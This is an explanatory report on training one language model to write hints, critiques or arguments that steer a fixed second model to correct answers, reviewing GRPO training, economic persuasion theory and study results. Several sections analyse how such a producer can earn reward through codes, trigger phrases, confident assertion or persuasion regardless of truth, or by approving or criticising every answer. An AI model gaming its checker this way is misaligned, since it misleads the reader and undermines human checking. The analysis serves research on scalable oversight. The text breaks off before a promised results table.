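# Training one model to write messages that lead another model to correct answers

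## What does it mean to train one model to help another answer?

Developers usually train a language model, a program that generates text, to give good answers itself. Over the past few years, researchers have also trained models to write messages that help a second model answer. The message can be advice, a hint, a criticism of a draft, an explanation or an argument. In the basic version, the model that writes the message receives a reward when the second model answers correctly.

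In this report, the *producer* is the model in training, and the *consumer* is the model that reads the producer's message and gives the final answer or verdict. The *label* is the known correct answer to a training question. A program can use it to mark the consumer's answer without human review.

In an invented example, a shirt costs 40 dollars after a 20 percent discount, and the question is what the original price was. The label is 50. Without help, the consumer tends to add 20 percent of 40 and answer 48. The producer writes, "The 40 dollars is 80 percent of the original price." The consumer reads this along with the question, divides 40 by 0.8 and answers 50, so the producer gets a reward of 1.

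### The objective

Write x for the question, y for the label, m for the message and C(x, m) for the answer the consumer gives after reading both. Sometimes the producer also has a private input z, such as a document, that the consumer never sees. The producer writes m from x and z. Training adjusts the producer's weights, θ, to maximise

J(θ) = E( 1[C(x, m) = y] )

The term 1[C(x, m) = y] equals 1 when the consumer's answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. Its expected value E is the consumer's accuracy, averaged over the training questions, the messages the producer might write and the answers the consumer might give. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) use almost exactly this objective for code in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*. Their consumer writes a program, the producer criticises it, the consumer revises it, and the reward is 1 if the revised program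 passes all its tests.

The message appears in the formula only inside C(x, m). No term measures whether the message is true, clear or relevant, so training rewards a message whenever the consumer then answers correctly. This kind of reward, computed from the consumer's final output after it has read the message, is called a *downstream reward*.

The producer can be trained with reinforcement learning, which needs only a score for each attempt and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The usual way to train a neural network, tracing an error back through the calculation to the weights that caused it, doesn't work here because the error can't be traced through the sampled words that pass between the two models, and often also because the consumer runs on another company's servers. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to Train Your Advisor* that an existing training program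 needs only one change, a call to the consumer between the producer's output and the scoring.

### One training step

Most of the recent studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics. GRPO samples several outputs for the same question and compares them. Here the outputs are the producer's messages. Suppose the producer writes four messages for the shirt question, and the consumer answers the question once with each message.

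| Message | Consumer's answer | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 dollars is 80 percent of the original price. | 50 | 1 | +1 |
| Work out 20 percent of 40 and add it back. | 48 | 0 | −1 |
| Read carefully and check your arithmetic. | 48 | 0 | −1 |
| The shop took the discount off the original price, not the sale price. | 50 | 1 | +1 |

The *advantage* is the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of spread). For scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successes get an advantage of +1 and the two failures get −1. The algorithm then changes the producer's weights to make the first and last messages more likely and the other two less likely. It also clips the change, so once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in the favoured direction, moving it further does not increase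 the training objective in that update. The consumer's weights do not change.

Every token in a message gets the same advantage. If a successful message contains one useful sentence and three that don't help, training reinforces all four. This matters more in long tasks, where the producer may give advice many times before receiving a score. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds a further training signal because a single reward for a whole episode does not show which piece of advice should have been different.

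If all the scores in a group agree, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with right-or-wrong scores the update scales with √(k(G−k))/G, where k of the G samples succeed. For four messages, this factor is 0.5 with two successes, about 0.43 with one or three, and 0 with none or four. They give the probability that all G scores agree as p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the chance that any one sample succeeds. If the consumer gets a question right only 5 percent of the time with the producer's messages, a group of eight will provide no training signal about two times in three.

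So the producer learns mainly from questions on which the message makes a difference. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) removes the other questions beforehand. It tests each training question with strong and weak prompts and keeps only the questions that the consumer answers correctly more often with the strong ones, which cuts the data by up to half for some benchmarks. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the consumer, using a pool of three models of different ability. A question moves to a stronger consumer after a group of failures and to a weaker one after a group of successes.

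Chance also affects the scores. The consumer samples its answer, so the empty advice to read carefully might have scored 1 if the consumer had happened to divide that time. Xie and colleagues found that these two layers of chance, in the message and then in the answer, made an older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), unstable. PPO trains an extra network to predict rewards, and the predictions were too noisy to help. To reduce this noise, *WST* (2025) has the consumer answer several times with each message and averages the scores. The reward is this average minus the average score with no message, so a positive reward means that the message improved the consumer's average score. Within a GRPO group, only the averaging helps, because the subtraction takes the same number off every score.

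### The penalty for straying

Since the reward ignores how a message reads, long training could push the producer toward strange text that happens to score well. The standard restraint is the *KL penalty*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trainer keeps an unchanged copy of a reference model, usually the producer as it was at the start. For each token in a message, it compares the probability p that the producer now gives that token with the probability q from the reference model. *DeepSeekMath* estimates the penalty for each token as

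q/p − log(q/p) − 1

This penalty is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. It is about 0.19 for a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4, and about 2.9 for one whose probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.5. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a coefficient, β, before subtracting it from the objective. In *DeepSeekMath* β is 0.04, so even the larger penalty is reduced to about 0.12, while advantages are around 1. The producer can therefore still change its wording a good deal if doing so earns enough reward.

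The penalty measures how far the producer's writing has moved from the starting model's, not whether it is honest, so a fluent, false argument may incur only a small penalty. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) notes that many implementations drop the penalty by setting β to 0, and Singhal and colleagues do the same. Knowing that a team used GRPO is therefore not enough to tell whether anything kept the producer's writing close to ordinary language.

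### Where the studies differ

Studies differ in what the producer knows, and in some it sees the correct answer. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, give their producer both the question and the full solution and ask for an explanation that connects them. This lets the producer start learning at once, whereas a model that must solve hard problems alone learns nothing until its first success. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, show their producer the reference solution and one of the consumer's failed attempts, so that the hint can address the mistake. A producer that sees the answer can simply include it in its message, and both teams penalise this.

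Other studies hide a document from the consumer. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), the producer summarises a passage, and the consumer answers a question about the passage from the summary alone. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024), the producer reads a short story, and the only parts of the story the consumer sees are the quotations the producer picks.

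The producer's only advantage may be that it is more capable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) give both models the same grade-school mathematics problems, but the producer is larger. The producer can also be the weaker model and have no private information, as in much of the work by Asawa and colleagues. Such a producer can still help because of what it learns in training. No prompt stated how long a review each of several users wanted, but one of their producers learned this solely from which outputs scored well.

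The producer may write its message before or after the consumer's first attempt. Asawa and colleagues try both, and report that showing the producer a first attempt worked better on complex tasks and guards against harmful advice, because the producer then only has to check the attempt. But the first attempt may already be right, and criticism can lead the consumer to replace it with a wrong answer. Xie and colleagues therefore count wrong answers that became right separately from right answers that became wrong. In less common arrangements, the producer rewrites the question itself (Zhou and colleagues), decides before every step of a long task whether to give advice (Agrawal and colleagues), or reads ten graded answers from the consumer and writes one prompt for the whole task (Singhal and colleagues).

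Perhaps the most important choice is whether the reward depends on the answer being correct or only on the consumer accepting it. Suppose the producer must argue for a wrong answer, that the shirt cost 48 dollars, and the consumer agrees. The producer receives the full reward if only acceptance counts, but none if the answer must be correct. Arnesen and colleagues reward acceptance, using the consumer's confidence in whichever answer the producer had to defend. They do this in debate, where an opposing speaker defends the other answer, and in consultancy, where a single speaker argues unopposed and is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Kirchner and colleagues combine the two kinds of reward, so that a helpful producer must be correct first and convincing second.

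Rewards for correctness also take several forms. Stöpler and colleagues measure how much the consumer's answer overlaps with the label. In some runs they also subtract a penalty for the summary's length, because otherwise the producer could copy out the whole passage. Cetin and colleagues measure how much probability the consumer assigns to the correct solution after the explanation, without having it write an answer. This gives a graded score rather than 0 or 1. Xia and colleagues favour hints with which the consumer succeeds about half the time, because they want it to learn from groups that mix correct and incorrect answers.

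That last design works only because the consumer is also being trained. Most of these studies use a *fixed consumer* (the papers usually say "frozen"), whose weights do not change while the producer trains. If both models change, a rising score is harder to interpret, because the messages may have improved or the consumer may have become better at the task or at reading this one producer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a scheme that updates the two in turn, so that the criticism stays matched to what the consumer can act on.

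The names for the two roles differ from paper to paper.

| Study | Name for the producer | Name for the consumer | The message | Consumer fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | advisor | student | advice on each question | yes |
| Agrawal and colleagues | advisor | executor | advice before each step | yes |
| Singhal and colleagues | advisor | task model | one prompt for a whole task | yes |
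| Zhou and colleagues | refiner | solver | a rewritten question | yes, from a pool of three |
| Xie and colleagues | critic | generator | criticism of a program | yes |
| *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics* | critic | actor | criticism of a draft | no |
| Xia and colleagues | hinter | reasoner | a hint after failed attempts | no |
| Cetin and colleagues | teacher | student | an explanation of a known solution | yes |
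| Stöpler and colleagues | speaker | listener | a summary of a hidden passage | yes |
| Arnesen and colleagues | debater or consultant | judge | an argument for an assigned answer | yes |
| Kirchner and colleagues | prover | verifier | a worked solution | no |

### Why not train the consumer itself?

Often only the company that made the consumer model can train it. The strongest commercial models are available only through an interface that accepts and returns text, which a producer can use. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier method with the same idea, directional stimulus prompting, in which a small model learns to write a hint for each input to a larger model that stays unchanged. Where the weights are open, Asawa and colleagues expect larger gains from training the consumer directly, so the producer is partly a substitute for that training.

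Cost is another reason. The producer can be small, with 4 to 9 billion parameters in several of these studies, and is cheap to train, but calls to the consumer may be expensive. Asawa and colleagues calculate that 200 questions, with 20 passes through the data and 8 messages per question, require 32,000 calls, which they estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. They train with a cheaper consumer and then swap in the expensive one. Zhou and colleagues aim to save money by training one producer to serve many consumers, which would replace a separate training run for each. Both plans depend on the messages still working for a consumer that wasn't used in training.

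The third reason concerns the reverse arrangement, a strong producer and a weak consumer. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) states that as models become more capable, less capable systems, including humans, still have to validate their output. Arnesen and colleagues give the example of a graduate-level physics solution, which takes domain expertise to confirm. In this line of work, the consumer stands in for a human checker, and researchers hope that training the producer so that a weak model can check its output will let people check it too. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that they study the easier case, in which at least some of the questions have labels.

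## What does a reward for the other model's right answers teach?

The downstream reward depends only on the consumer's final answer, so quite different messages can earn it. Suppose the shirt question now has two options, 50 dollars and 48 dollars. Each of these messages could lead a consumer to choose 50, and each would then score 1.

| Kind of message | Example | Why the consumer chooses 50 |
|---|---|---|
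| Evidence | The 40 dollars is 80 percent of the original price. | It divides 40 by 0.8. |
| Bare answer | The answer is 50. | It copies the answer. |
| Code | Read the question slowly. | It connects "slowly" with the first option and "carefully" with the second. |
| Trigger phrase | Official answer key: 50. | This particular model adopts whatever follows "official answer key". |

If these four messages made up one GRPO group, every advantage would be zero, so the update would not favour the evidence over the other messages. Over many questions the reward may even favour the bare answer, because a consumer given the evidence still has to do the division and will sometimes get it wrong, whereas it only has to copy "The answer is 50".

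Researchers who grade explanations by how well a model can predict the label from them face the same problem. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh. The explanation "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator" repeats the question with the answer filled in and gives no reason, but a model can easily predict the label from it. On a set of commonsense questions, two accuracy-based measures gave such restatements quite high scores, though human-written explanations scored highest.

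### When evidence earns more than assertion

The difference between evidence and assertion matters when the producer is wrong. The producer can write "The answer is 48" as easily as "The answer is 50", and a consumer that copies answers will copy either. If the producer has to show its working, the consumer has a chance to notice the mistake. The following calculation illustrates this with invented numbers.

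For a question with two possible answers, let p be how often the producer backs the right one. Let a be the consumer's acceptance rate when the producer is right, and r its rejection rate when the producer is wrong. Then

accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The consumer is right if it accepts a right answer, which happens with probability p·a. It is also right if it rejects a wrong answer, because only the right one is left. This happens with probability (1 − p)·r.

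Imagine a producer backs the right answer 80 percent of the time. If it merely asserts its answer and the consumer always believes it, then a = 1 and r = 0, and accuracy is 80 percent. If the producer gives evidence instead, the consumer might misunderstand some good arguments, so that a falls to 0.95, but recognise half of the bad ones, so that r rises to 0.5. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 86 percent, so the reward favours evidence in this example.

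In general, evidence beats an assertion that the consumer always believes when

(1 − p)·r > p·(1 − a)

Evidence gives higher accuracy than assertion only if the consumer corrects more wrong answers than it rejects right ones. With a = 0.95 and r = 0.5, this requires p below about 0.91. At p = 0.99, assertion gives 99 percent accuracy and evidence gives about 94.6 percent, so training would favour assertion. The more accurate the producer is, the less it gains from giving reasons.

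Most real questions have more than two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong one doesn't reveal the right one. If the consumer finds the right answer only 40 percent of the time after rejecting a wrong one, the advantage of evidence in the 80 percent example disappears, because accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.4, which is also 80 percent.

Assertions can make the consumer less accurate than it would be with no message. Suppose a consumer scores 70 percent alone, and the producer backs the right answer only 60 percent of the time. If the consumer always follows the producer, its accuracy drops to 60 percent. If the messages gave evidence instead, with the same a and r as before, its accuracy would rise to 77 percent. GRPO may not correct this, because it compares messages with one another and not with the absence of a message. A vague message that left the consumer to its own judgement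 would score better on average than the assertions, but training can reinforce such a message only if the producer happens to write one.

### When the producer sees the label

If the producer sees the label in training, as in the work of Cetin and colleagues and Xia and colleagues, and always backs it, then p = 1 and the formula becomes

accuracy = a

In training, the consumer never reads a message that supports a wrong answer, so the reward doesn't depend on how often the consumer would reject one. The reward therefore teaches the producer only to get its answer accepted.

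This does little harm if the consumer accepts answers only when the reasoning is sound, because sound reasoning is then the way to raise a. But many consumers will also accept a confident tone or an official-sounding phrase, and these earn the producer just as much reward. The harm appears when the producer has to work without the label. Suppose it then backs the right answer 80 percent of the time. A producer that learned to give evidence leads the consumer to the right answer 86 percent of the time, and one that learned to make the consumer believe whatever it writes does so 80 percent of the time. In training, though, the second producer scored higher, 100 percent against 95.

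Hiding the label puts r back in the formula, but with a small weight. Raising a by one percentage point adds p points to accuracy, while raising r by one point adds 1 − p. At p = 0.8, accepting right answers counts four times as much as rejecting wrong ones, and at p = 0.99 it counts 99 times as much.

Some studies reward acceptance directly. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, train a producer to move a fixed consumer's stance towards a chosen claim, whether or not the claim is true. In the two-answer illustration, such a producer would earn p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − r), so it would lose reward whenever the consumer rejected a wrong answer. If the producer always backs the label (p = 1), this also reduces to a, and a reward for correct answers equals a reward for persuasion.

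### What economists assume about the reader

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses a sender who knows a number and can send any message about it to a receiver whose interests differ from the sender's. The receiver then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this *cheap talk* because sending a message doesn't itself change the sender's payoff, and the receiver can't check whether the message is true.

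In a standard version, the number ω is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants to choose an action equal to ω, and the sender wants the action to be ω + b, where b is the sender's bias. For example, the sender could be a dealer who knows how good a used car is and wants the buyer to think it is slightly better.

If the buyer believed exact figures, the dealer would add b to them. A buyer who expected this would subtract b, the dealer would add more, and exact figures would stop being informative. Crawford and Sobel show that in equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the sender (here, the dealer) reveals only which of several intervals contains the number. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem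 still holds.

With a bias of b = 0.12, there can be at most two intervals, from 0 to 0.26 and from 0.26 to 1. The receiver chooses the middle of the reported interval, 0.13 or 0.63. A sender whose number is exactly 0.26 wants the receiver to choose 0.38, which is equally far from 0.13 and 0.63, so it gains nothing by misreporting. With a bias of 0.01 there can be seven intervals, and with no bias the sender can reveal its exact number.

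A producer rewarded for correct answers has no bias in this sense, because it gains exactly when the consumer is right. The theory then allows full disclosure, but it does not favour ordinary language. The outcome depends on which numbers the sender groups under the same message, so a code works as well as a plain statement if the receiver knows what it means.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies a sender who commits to a rule for disclosing information before learning the facts and cannot distort the result afterwards. In its example, a prosecutor chooses how to investigate defendants, 30 percent of whom are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30 percent of cases. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3 in 7 of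 the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60.

The judge knows all this and gains nothing from the investigation. She is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, or 70 percent of the time. She would be right equally often if she acquitted everyone without any evidence. However, messages cannot make a receiver's decisions worse on average if she knows the sender's rule and updates correctly, because she can give each message the weight its evidence warrants.

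Crawford and Sobel's receiver also correctly anticipates the sender's strategy, but a fixed consumer might not. Its earlier training may have made it sceptical in general, but it cannot learn during the producer's training how often this producer's messages support wrong answers. If a judge believes every accusation, the prosecutor can accuse all 100 defendants, and the judge will convict them all and be right 30 percent of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gets their sender more than commitment does, which is 60 convictions in this example, but that limit applies only to a receiver who reasons correctly.

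People do not always meet this standard either. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites research in which receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

Checking claims can partly make up for a receiver's credulity. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) describes a game in which the sender mixes claims that the receiver can check, at a cost, with claims it can't. The sender is penalized if a reliable check contradicts it. Language models playing the sender shifted between fabrication, exaggeration and omission as the amount the receiver could check changed. Models that did well as senders often did worse as receivers, so a model's skill at persuading is a poor guide to how well it resists persuasion.

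### How language models behave as senders

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) used the cheap-talk game to test eight language models. Each model saw the number, its bias and the payoff rule, and wrote a short message. A statistical program trained on other messages and their numbers then estimated the number from the message. The study scored how much the messages revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

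| Bias b | Most intervals possible in equilibrium | Information revealed in that equilibrium | Information the models revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its messages. The other models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the theory allows. They typically stated the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

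Some of the models could play the equilibrium strategy. When the prompt gave the number of intervals, the four reasoning models (models that work through a problem before answering) stated a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the other four models almost never did.

These results do not show that the models are honest. The models exaggerated in their reports, which was harmless because the program had learned to subtract the bias. But a fixed consumer that took the reports literally would choose ω + b, exactly what the sender wants. The sender also does better by disclosing the number to the program. At a bias of 0.12, it loses 0.014 on average (the squared distance from the action it wants) if it reveals the number, and about 0.05 if it reports only the two intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results do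 not show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

The study's senders also had no training in the game. The study cites simulations in which senders trained on it by reinforcement learning tended to reveal less as their bias grew. Those senders are closer to a producer trained to win acceptance.

A mistake in the analysis shows how much the measured information depends on the program that reads the messages. The original program confused the labels of intervals with their endpoints. At a bias of 0.01, when the prompt gave the number of intervals, GPT-5.5 stated the seven correct intervals in 80 percent of its messages, but the program measured the information revealed as only 0.17. A corrected program measured 0.54 from the same messages.

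### Information a reader can use

The scale in that study is based on *mutual information*, Claude Shannon's measure of how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It suits a sender that knows something the receiver doesn't, but not a producer that reads the same question as the consumer and merely computes better, like the larger model in the work of Kirchner and colleagues. The price and the discount already determine what the shirt originally cost, so an ideal reasoner who has read the question has no uncertainty left. Even the most helpful message therefore adds zero bits, although the consumer answers 48 without help and 50 with it.

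*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of information that depends on what the reader can compute. In its example, an encrypted text contains as much information as the original in Shannon's terms, because unlimited computation could recover one from the other, but a person can do almost nothing with it. Decrypting the text makes the information usable. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that such processing makes existing information more usable without creating any. A producer does the same when it works out a step for the consumer.

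The definition starts with a set V of predictors, such as all the models one could obtain by training a certain neural network. Each predictor f reads an input and gives a probability to each possible answer. If it gives the right answer y a probability of f(y), its surprise is −log₂ f(y) bits. The usable uncertainty H_V is the average surprise of the best predictor in V. Using a conditional version of the measure that Chen and colleagues also employ, the value of a message M to a reader who already has the question X is

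I_V(M → Y | X) = H_V(Y | X) − H_V(Y | X, M)

For instance, if the best predictor gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 from the question alone, the answer's surprisal is 1 bit. If adding the message raises the probability to 0.9, the surprisal falls to about 0.15 bits. The message has then supplied about 0.85 bits of usable information, although the mutual information it adds may be zero.

Usable information is never negative under this definition, because Xu and colleagues require V to include predictors that ignore the extra input. A fixed consumer is a single predictor and may be unable to ignore a bad message, so the same subtraction applied to its own probabilities can give a negative result. For example, if a message lowers the probability the consumer assigns to the right answer from 0.7 to 0.6, the loss is about 0.22 bits. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges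 for Machines* that the value can be negative for an individual example even with the best predictors.

Usable information explains how a producer with no private knowledge can help, but it does not distinguish between the four messages about the shirt. A bare answer provides a lot of usable information, and so does a code if the reader knows it. Chen and colleagues distinguish an explanation from a bare answer by counting only the information the explanation adds to a sentence that already states the answer. Identifying codes and trigger phrases requires comparing readers, because these messages may be useful to one model but not to another model or a person.

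Frey and Ethayarajh make a comparison of this kind with more than six million Etsy product listings. They had a language model select products and measured how much usable information the listings contained about its decisions. This amount rose by 0.143 bits after the release of ChatGPT, over 40 percent of the largest possible increase. In a study with human readers, they found little or no change. The measure reflects how well a listing predicts the model's choice, not whether the product is good, and the data do not show whether sellers intended the effect. But text can evidently become more effective on machines while human readers notice almost no difference.

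## How much do trained messages raise accuracy?

Trained messages have usually raised a fixed consumer's accuracy by 2 to 13 percentage points. But a consumer may also improve simply because it gets a second attempt, so a comparison with its first answer can overstate the messages' effect. The more informative studies also test messages from an untrained producer, or a bare request to improve the answer.

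### Early producers, 2022 to 2023

In *Rainier*, Liu, Hallinan and colleagues (2022) trained a producer to write one-sentence facts that help with multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. For a question about what happens to the amount of matter in an object if its mass gets bigger, the producer wrote, "The mass of an object is proportional to the amount of matter it contains." The consumer was UnifiedQA, a question-answering model. Both models had 0.77 billion parameters.

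The producer first learned to imitate facts from a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for its effect on the consumer. Let d₀ be the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer in the consumer's scoring without the message, and d₁ the lead with it. The reward was

r = ½ [tanh(d₁) − tanh(d₀)]

Tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the reward is close to +1 when a message turns a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one, close to −1 in the opposite case, and close to 0 when the message changes little.

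On five datasets that the producer had trained on, its messages raised the consumer's average accuracy from 55.1 to 60.4 percent. On four new datasets, they raised it from 39.6 to 41.5 percent. Imitation alone gave 57.0 and 40.7 percent, so reinforcement learning added 3.4 points on the first group and 0.8 on the second. Facts taken directly from GPT-3, the larger model that the producer had learned to imitate, gave 59.5 and 45.0 percent, slightly below the producer's results on the first group but well above them on the second.

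Some facts also turned the consumer's right answer into a wrong one. Three annotators examined 246 such facts and 420 that had done the reverse, without knowing which were which. They considered 62 percent of the first group harmful and 84 percent of the second helpful, so most of the facts affected the consumer much as a person would expect.

In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a similarly sized producer to criticise the work of GPT-3, a consumer more than 200 times larger. In one task, GPT-3 put a list of 3 to 12 words in alphabetical order and then revised its attempt.

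| What GPT-3 read before revising | Lists in the correct order |
|---|---|
| No revision (first attempt) | 63.7% |
| Criticism from a producer trained only on examples | 38.9% |
| "Improve the answer." | 65.9% |
| Criticism from the producer after reinforcement learning | 66.1% |
| Criticism known to be correct | 75.9% |

The example criticisms described artificial mistakes that differed from the ones GPT-3 makes, and a producer trained only to imitate those criticisms misled GPT-3 badly. Reinforcement learning recovered 27 points, but the resulting producer beat a three-word request by only 0.2 points in a single round. It did better over several rounds, correcting up to seven more lists, while repeated requests to improve gained nothing and occasionally led GPT-3 to scramble a list that was already right. The last row of the table shows that GPT-3 could have made use of better criticism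 than the producer wrote.

In *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023), Li, Peng and colleagues trained a small model to write keywords for ChatGPT to include in a news summary. The main reward measured how many words and phrases the summary shared with a human-written one. An additional reward added 1 for each keyword that appeared in the human summary and subtracted 0.2 for each one that did not. Training on 1,000 to 4,000 articles raised ChatGPT's scores on several overlap measures by 1 to 2 points. On a dialogue benchmark, training on 80 conversations gave a relative improvement of up to 41.4 percent.

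A summary can get a higher overlap score without being better. Li and colleagues point out that ChatGPT already summarises well but may not match the style and emphasis of the reference. A producer that has learned which points a particular writer would stress can help even a much more capable consumer, because the consumer cannot determine this from the article alone.

### Advisor Models

Asawa and colleagues trained small open models as producers for inexpensive commercial consumers, on tasks that require specialised knowledge. They compared these producers with GEPA, a method in which a language model reviews past attempts and revises a single prompt for the whole task. GEPA could use as many reward evaluations as the producer's training did.

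| Task and measure | Consumer | Alone | Untrained producer | GEPA | Trained producer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax questions, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 58.4 | 76.8 |
| Kalamang translation, chrF | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 33.0 | 45.8 |
| Software issues, % solved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.2 | 52.6 | not run | 61.2 |
| Software issues, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | not run | 14.4 |

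In the tax task, the consumer reads a person's financial details and the filing instructions, and calculates the tax due or the refund. The producer comments on this first attempt, and the consumer then revises it. The untrained producer's comments cost the consumer almost 13 points. This can happen whenever a message leads to a revision, because the change in accuracy is

(1 − c)·f − c·s

where c is the consumer's accuracy before the message, f is the share of wrong answers that the message fixes and s is the share of right answers that it spoils. For example, if comments fixed 20 percent of the wrong answers but spoiled 30 percent of the right ones, accuracy would fall from 64.8 to 52.4 percent. To help at all, a producer needs f to be more than 1.8 times s when the consumer starts at 64.8 percent, and more than 9 times s when it starts at 90 percent. A strong consumer is harder to help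 because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

The tax result comes from only 25 test questions, all from the easiest level of the benchmark, so a gain of 12 points means three more correct answers. One run through 25 questions can't produce a score such as 64.8 percent, so the figures must be averages over several runs. Averaging reduces the effect of chance in the models' answers, but not in which questions were chosen, so the size of the gain remains quite uncertain.

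The Kalamang task tests translation into English from a language with very little written material. The models receive the sentence and translations of similar fragments. The chrF score, from 0 to 100, measures the overlap in short character sequences between a translation and a reference translation, combining how much of the translation matches the reference with how much of the reference it covers. A human expert scored 51.6, and the trained producer closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o mini and the expert. The producer learned from 200 sentences and was tested on 50.

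In the software task, the producer gave advice every five steps to the consumer, an agent that fixes problems in a code repository. The reward counted both success and speed. With the untrained producer's advice, the agent worked faster but solved fewer issues. Training the producer restored the original success rate and kept nearly all of the speedup. One change was that the trained producer told the agent to search files for a term instead of listing folder contents. Simply asking the agent to be efficient made no measurable difference.

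With GPT-4o mini as the consumer, the producers that had to learn five users' unstated preferences scored 0.94 out of 1 for review length and matched reading levels 99.6 percent of the time. They outperformed a prompt that listed every user's preferences. The review-length producer's instructions included a hint that length might matter. Without the hint, it scored about 0.75 after five passes through the training data but caught up after twenty.

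All these scores are for the consumers that took part in training, though the producers also helped some stronger models. Asawa and colleagues expected that training the consumer directly would work better, and it did. When a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters advised one with 7 billion on Kalamang, the larger model's score rose from 31.17 to 38.98 chrF. Training the larger model on the task instead raised its score to 42.38, so advice gave about 70 percent of the gain from direct training.

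### Do critics learn to judge answers?

A producer has to tell right answers from wrong ones to fix the wrong ones without spoiling the rest. In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined whether a downstream reward teaches this. They trained a consumer to solve maths problems and revise its solutions in response to criticism, then kept it fixed. The producer, built from the same base model, read each solution, judged whether it was correct and criticised it.

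They tried three downstream rewards on grade-school maths problems:

- 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise.
- The revised answer's score minus the original answer's score.
- 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

The first two rewards both made the producer too cautious. The consumer changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but it did not correct many more wrong answers. The similar effects make sense because both rewards rank criticisms of the same answer in the same order. The 1-and-0.2 reward made the producer too aggressive, so the consumer corrected more wrong answers but still changed right answers to wrong ones. Under each of the three rewards, the producer got better at judging either right or wrong answers and worse at judging the other kind.

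An invented example shows how a producer can earn reward without judging whether answers are right. Suppose 70 percent of first answers are right. The consumer keeps every answer the producer approves. Of the answers the producer criticises, the consumer keeps 80 percent of the right ones and fixes 30 percent of the wrong ones.

| What the producer does | Average reward, 1 for any correct revision | Average reward, 1 for a fix and 0.2 for keeping a right answer |
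|---|---|---|
| Approves every answer | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Criticises every answer | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Criticises only wrong answers | 0.79 | 0.23 |

Accurate judgement gets the highest reward in both columns. But a producer that cannot yet judge accurately scores better by approving everything under one reward and criticising everything under the other, so training can push it towards either habit before it learns to judge.

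Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the producer earns a reward only when its verdict on the original answer is correct, whatever the consumer does next. In the second, it earns 1 for a correct revision plus 0.2 for a correct verdict, and a KL penalty keeps it close to the model from the first stage. The table gives results for models with 7 billion parameters on MATH (competition problems) and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra problems).

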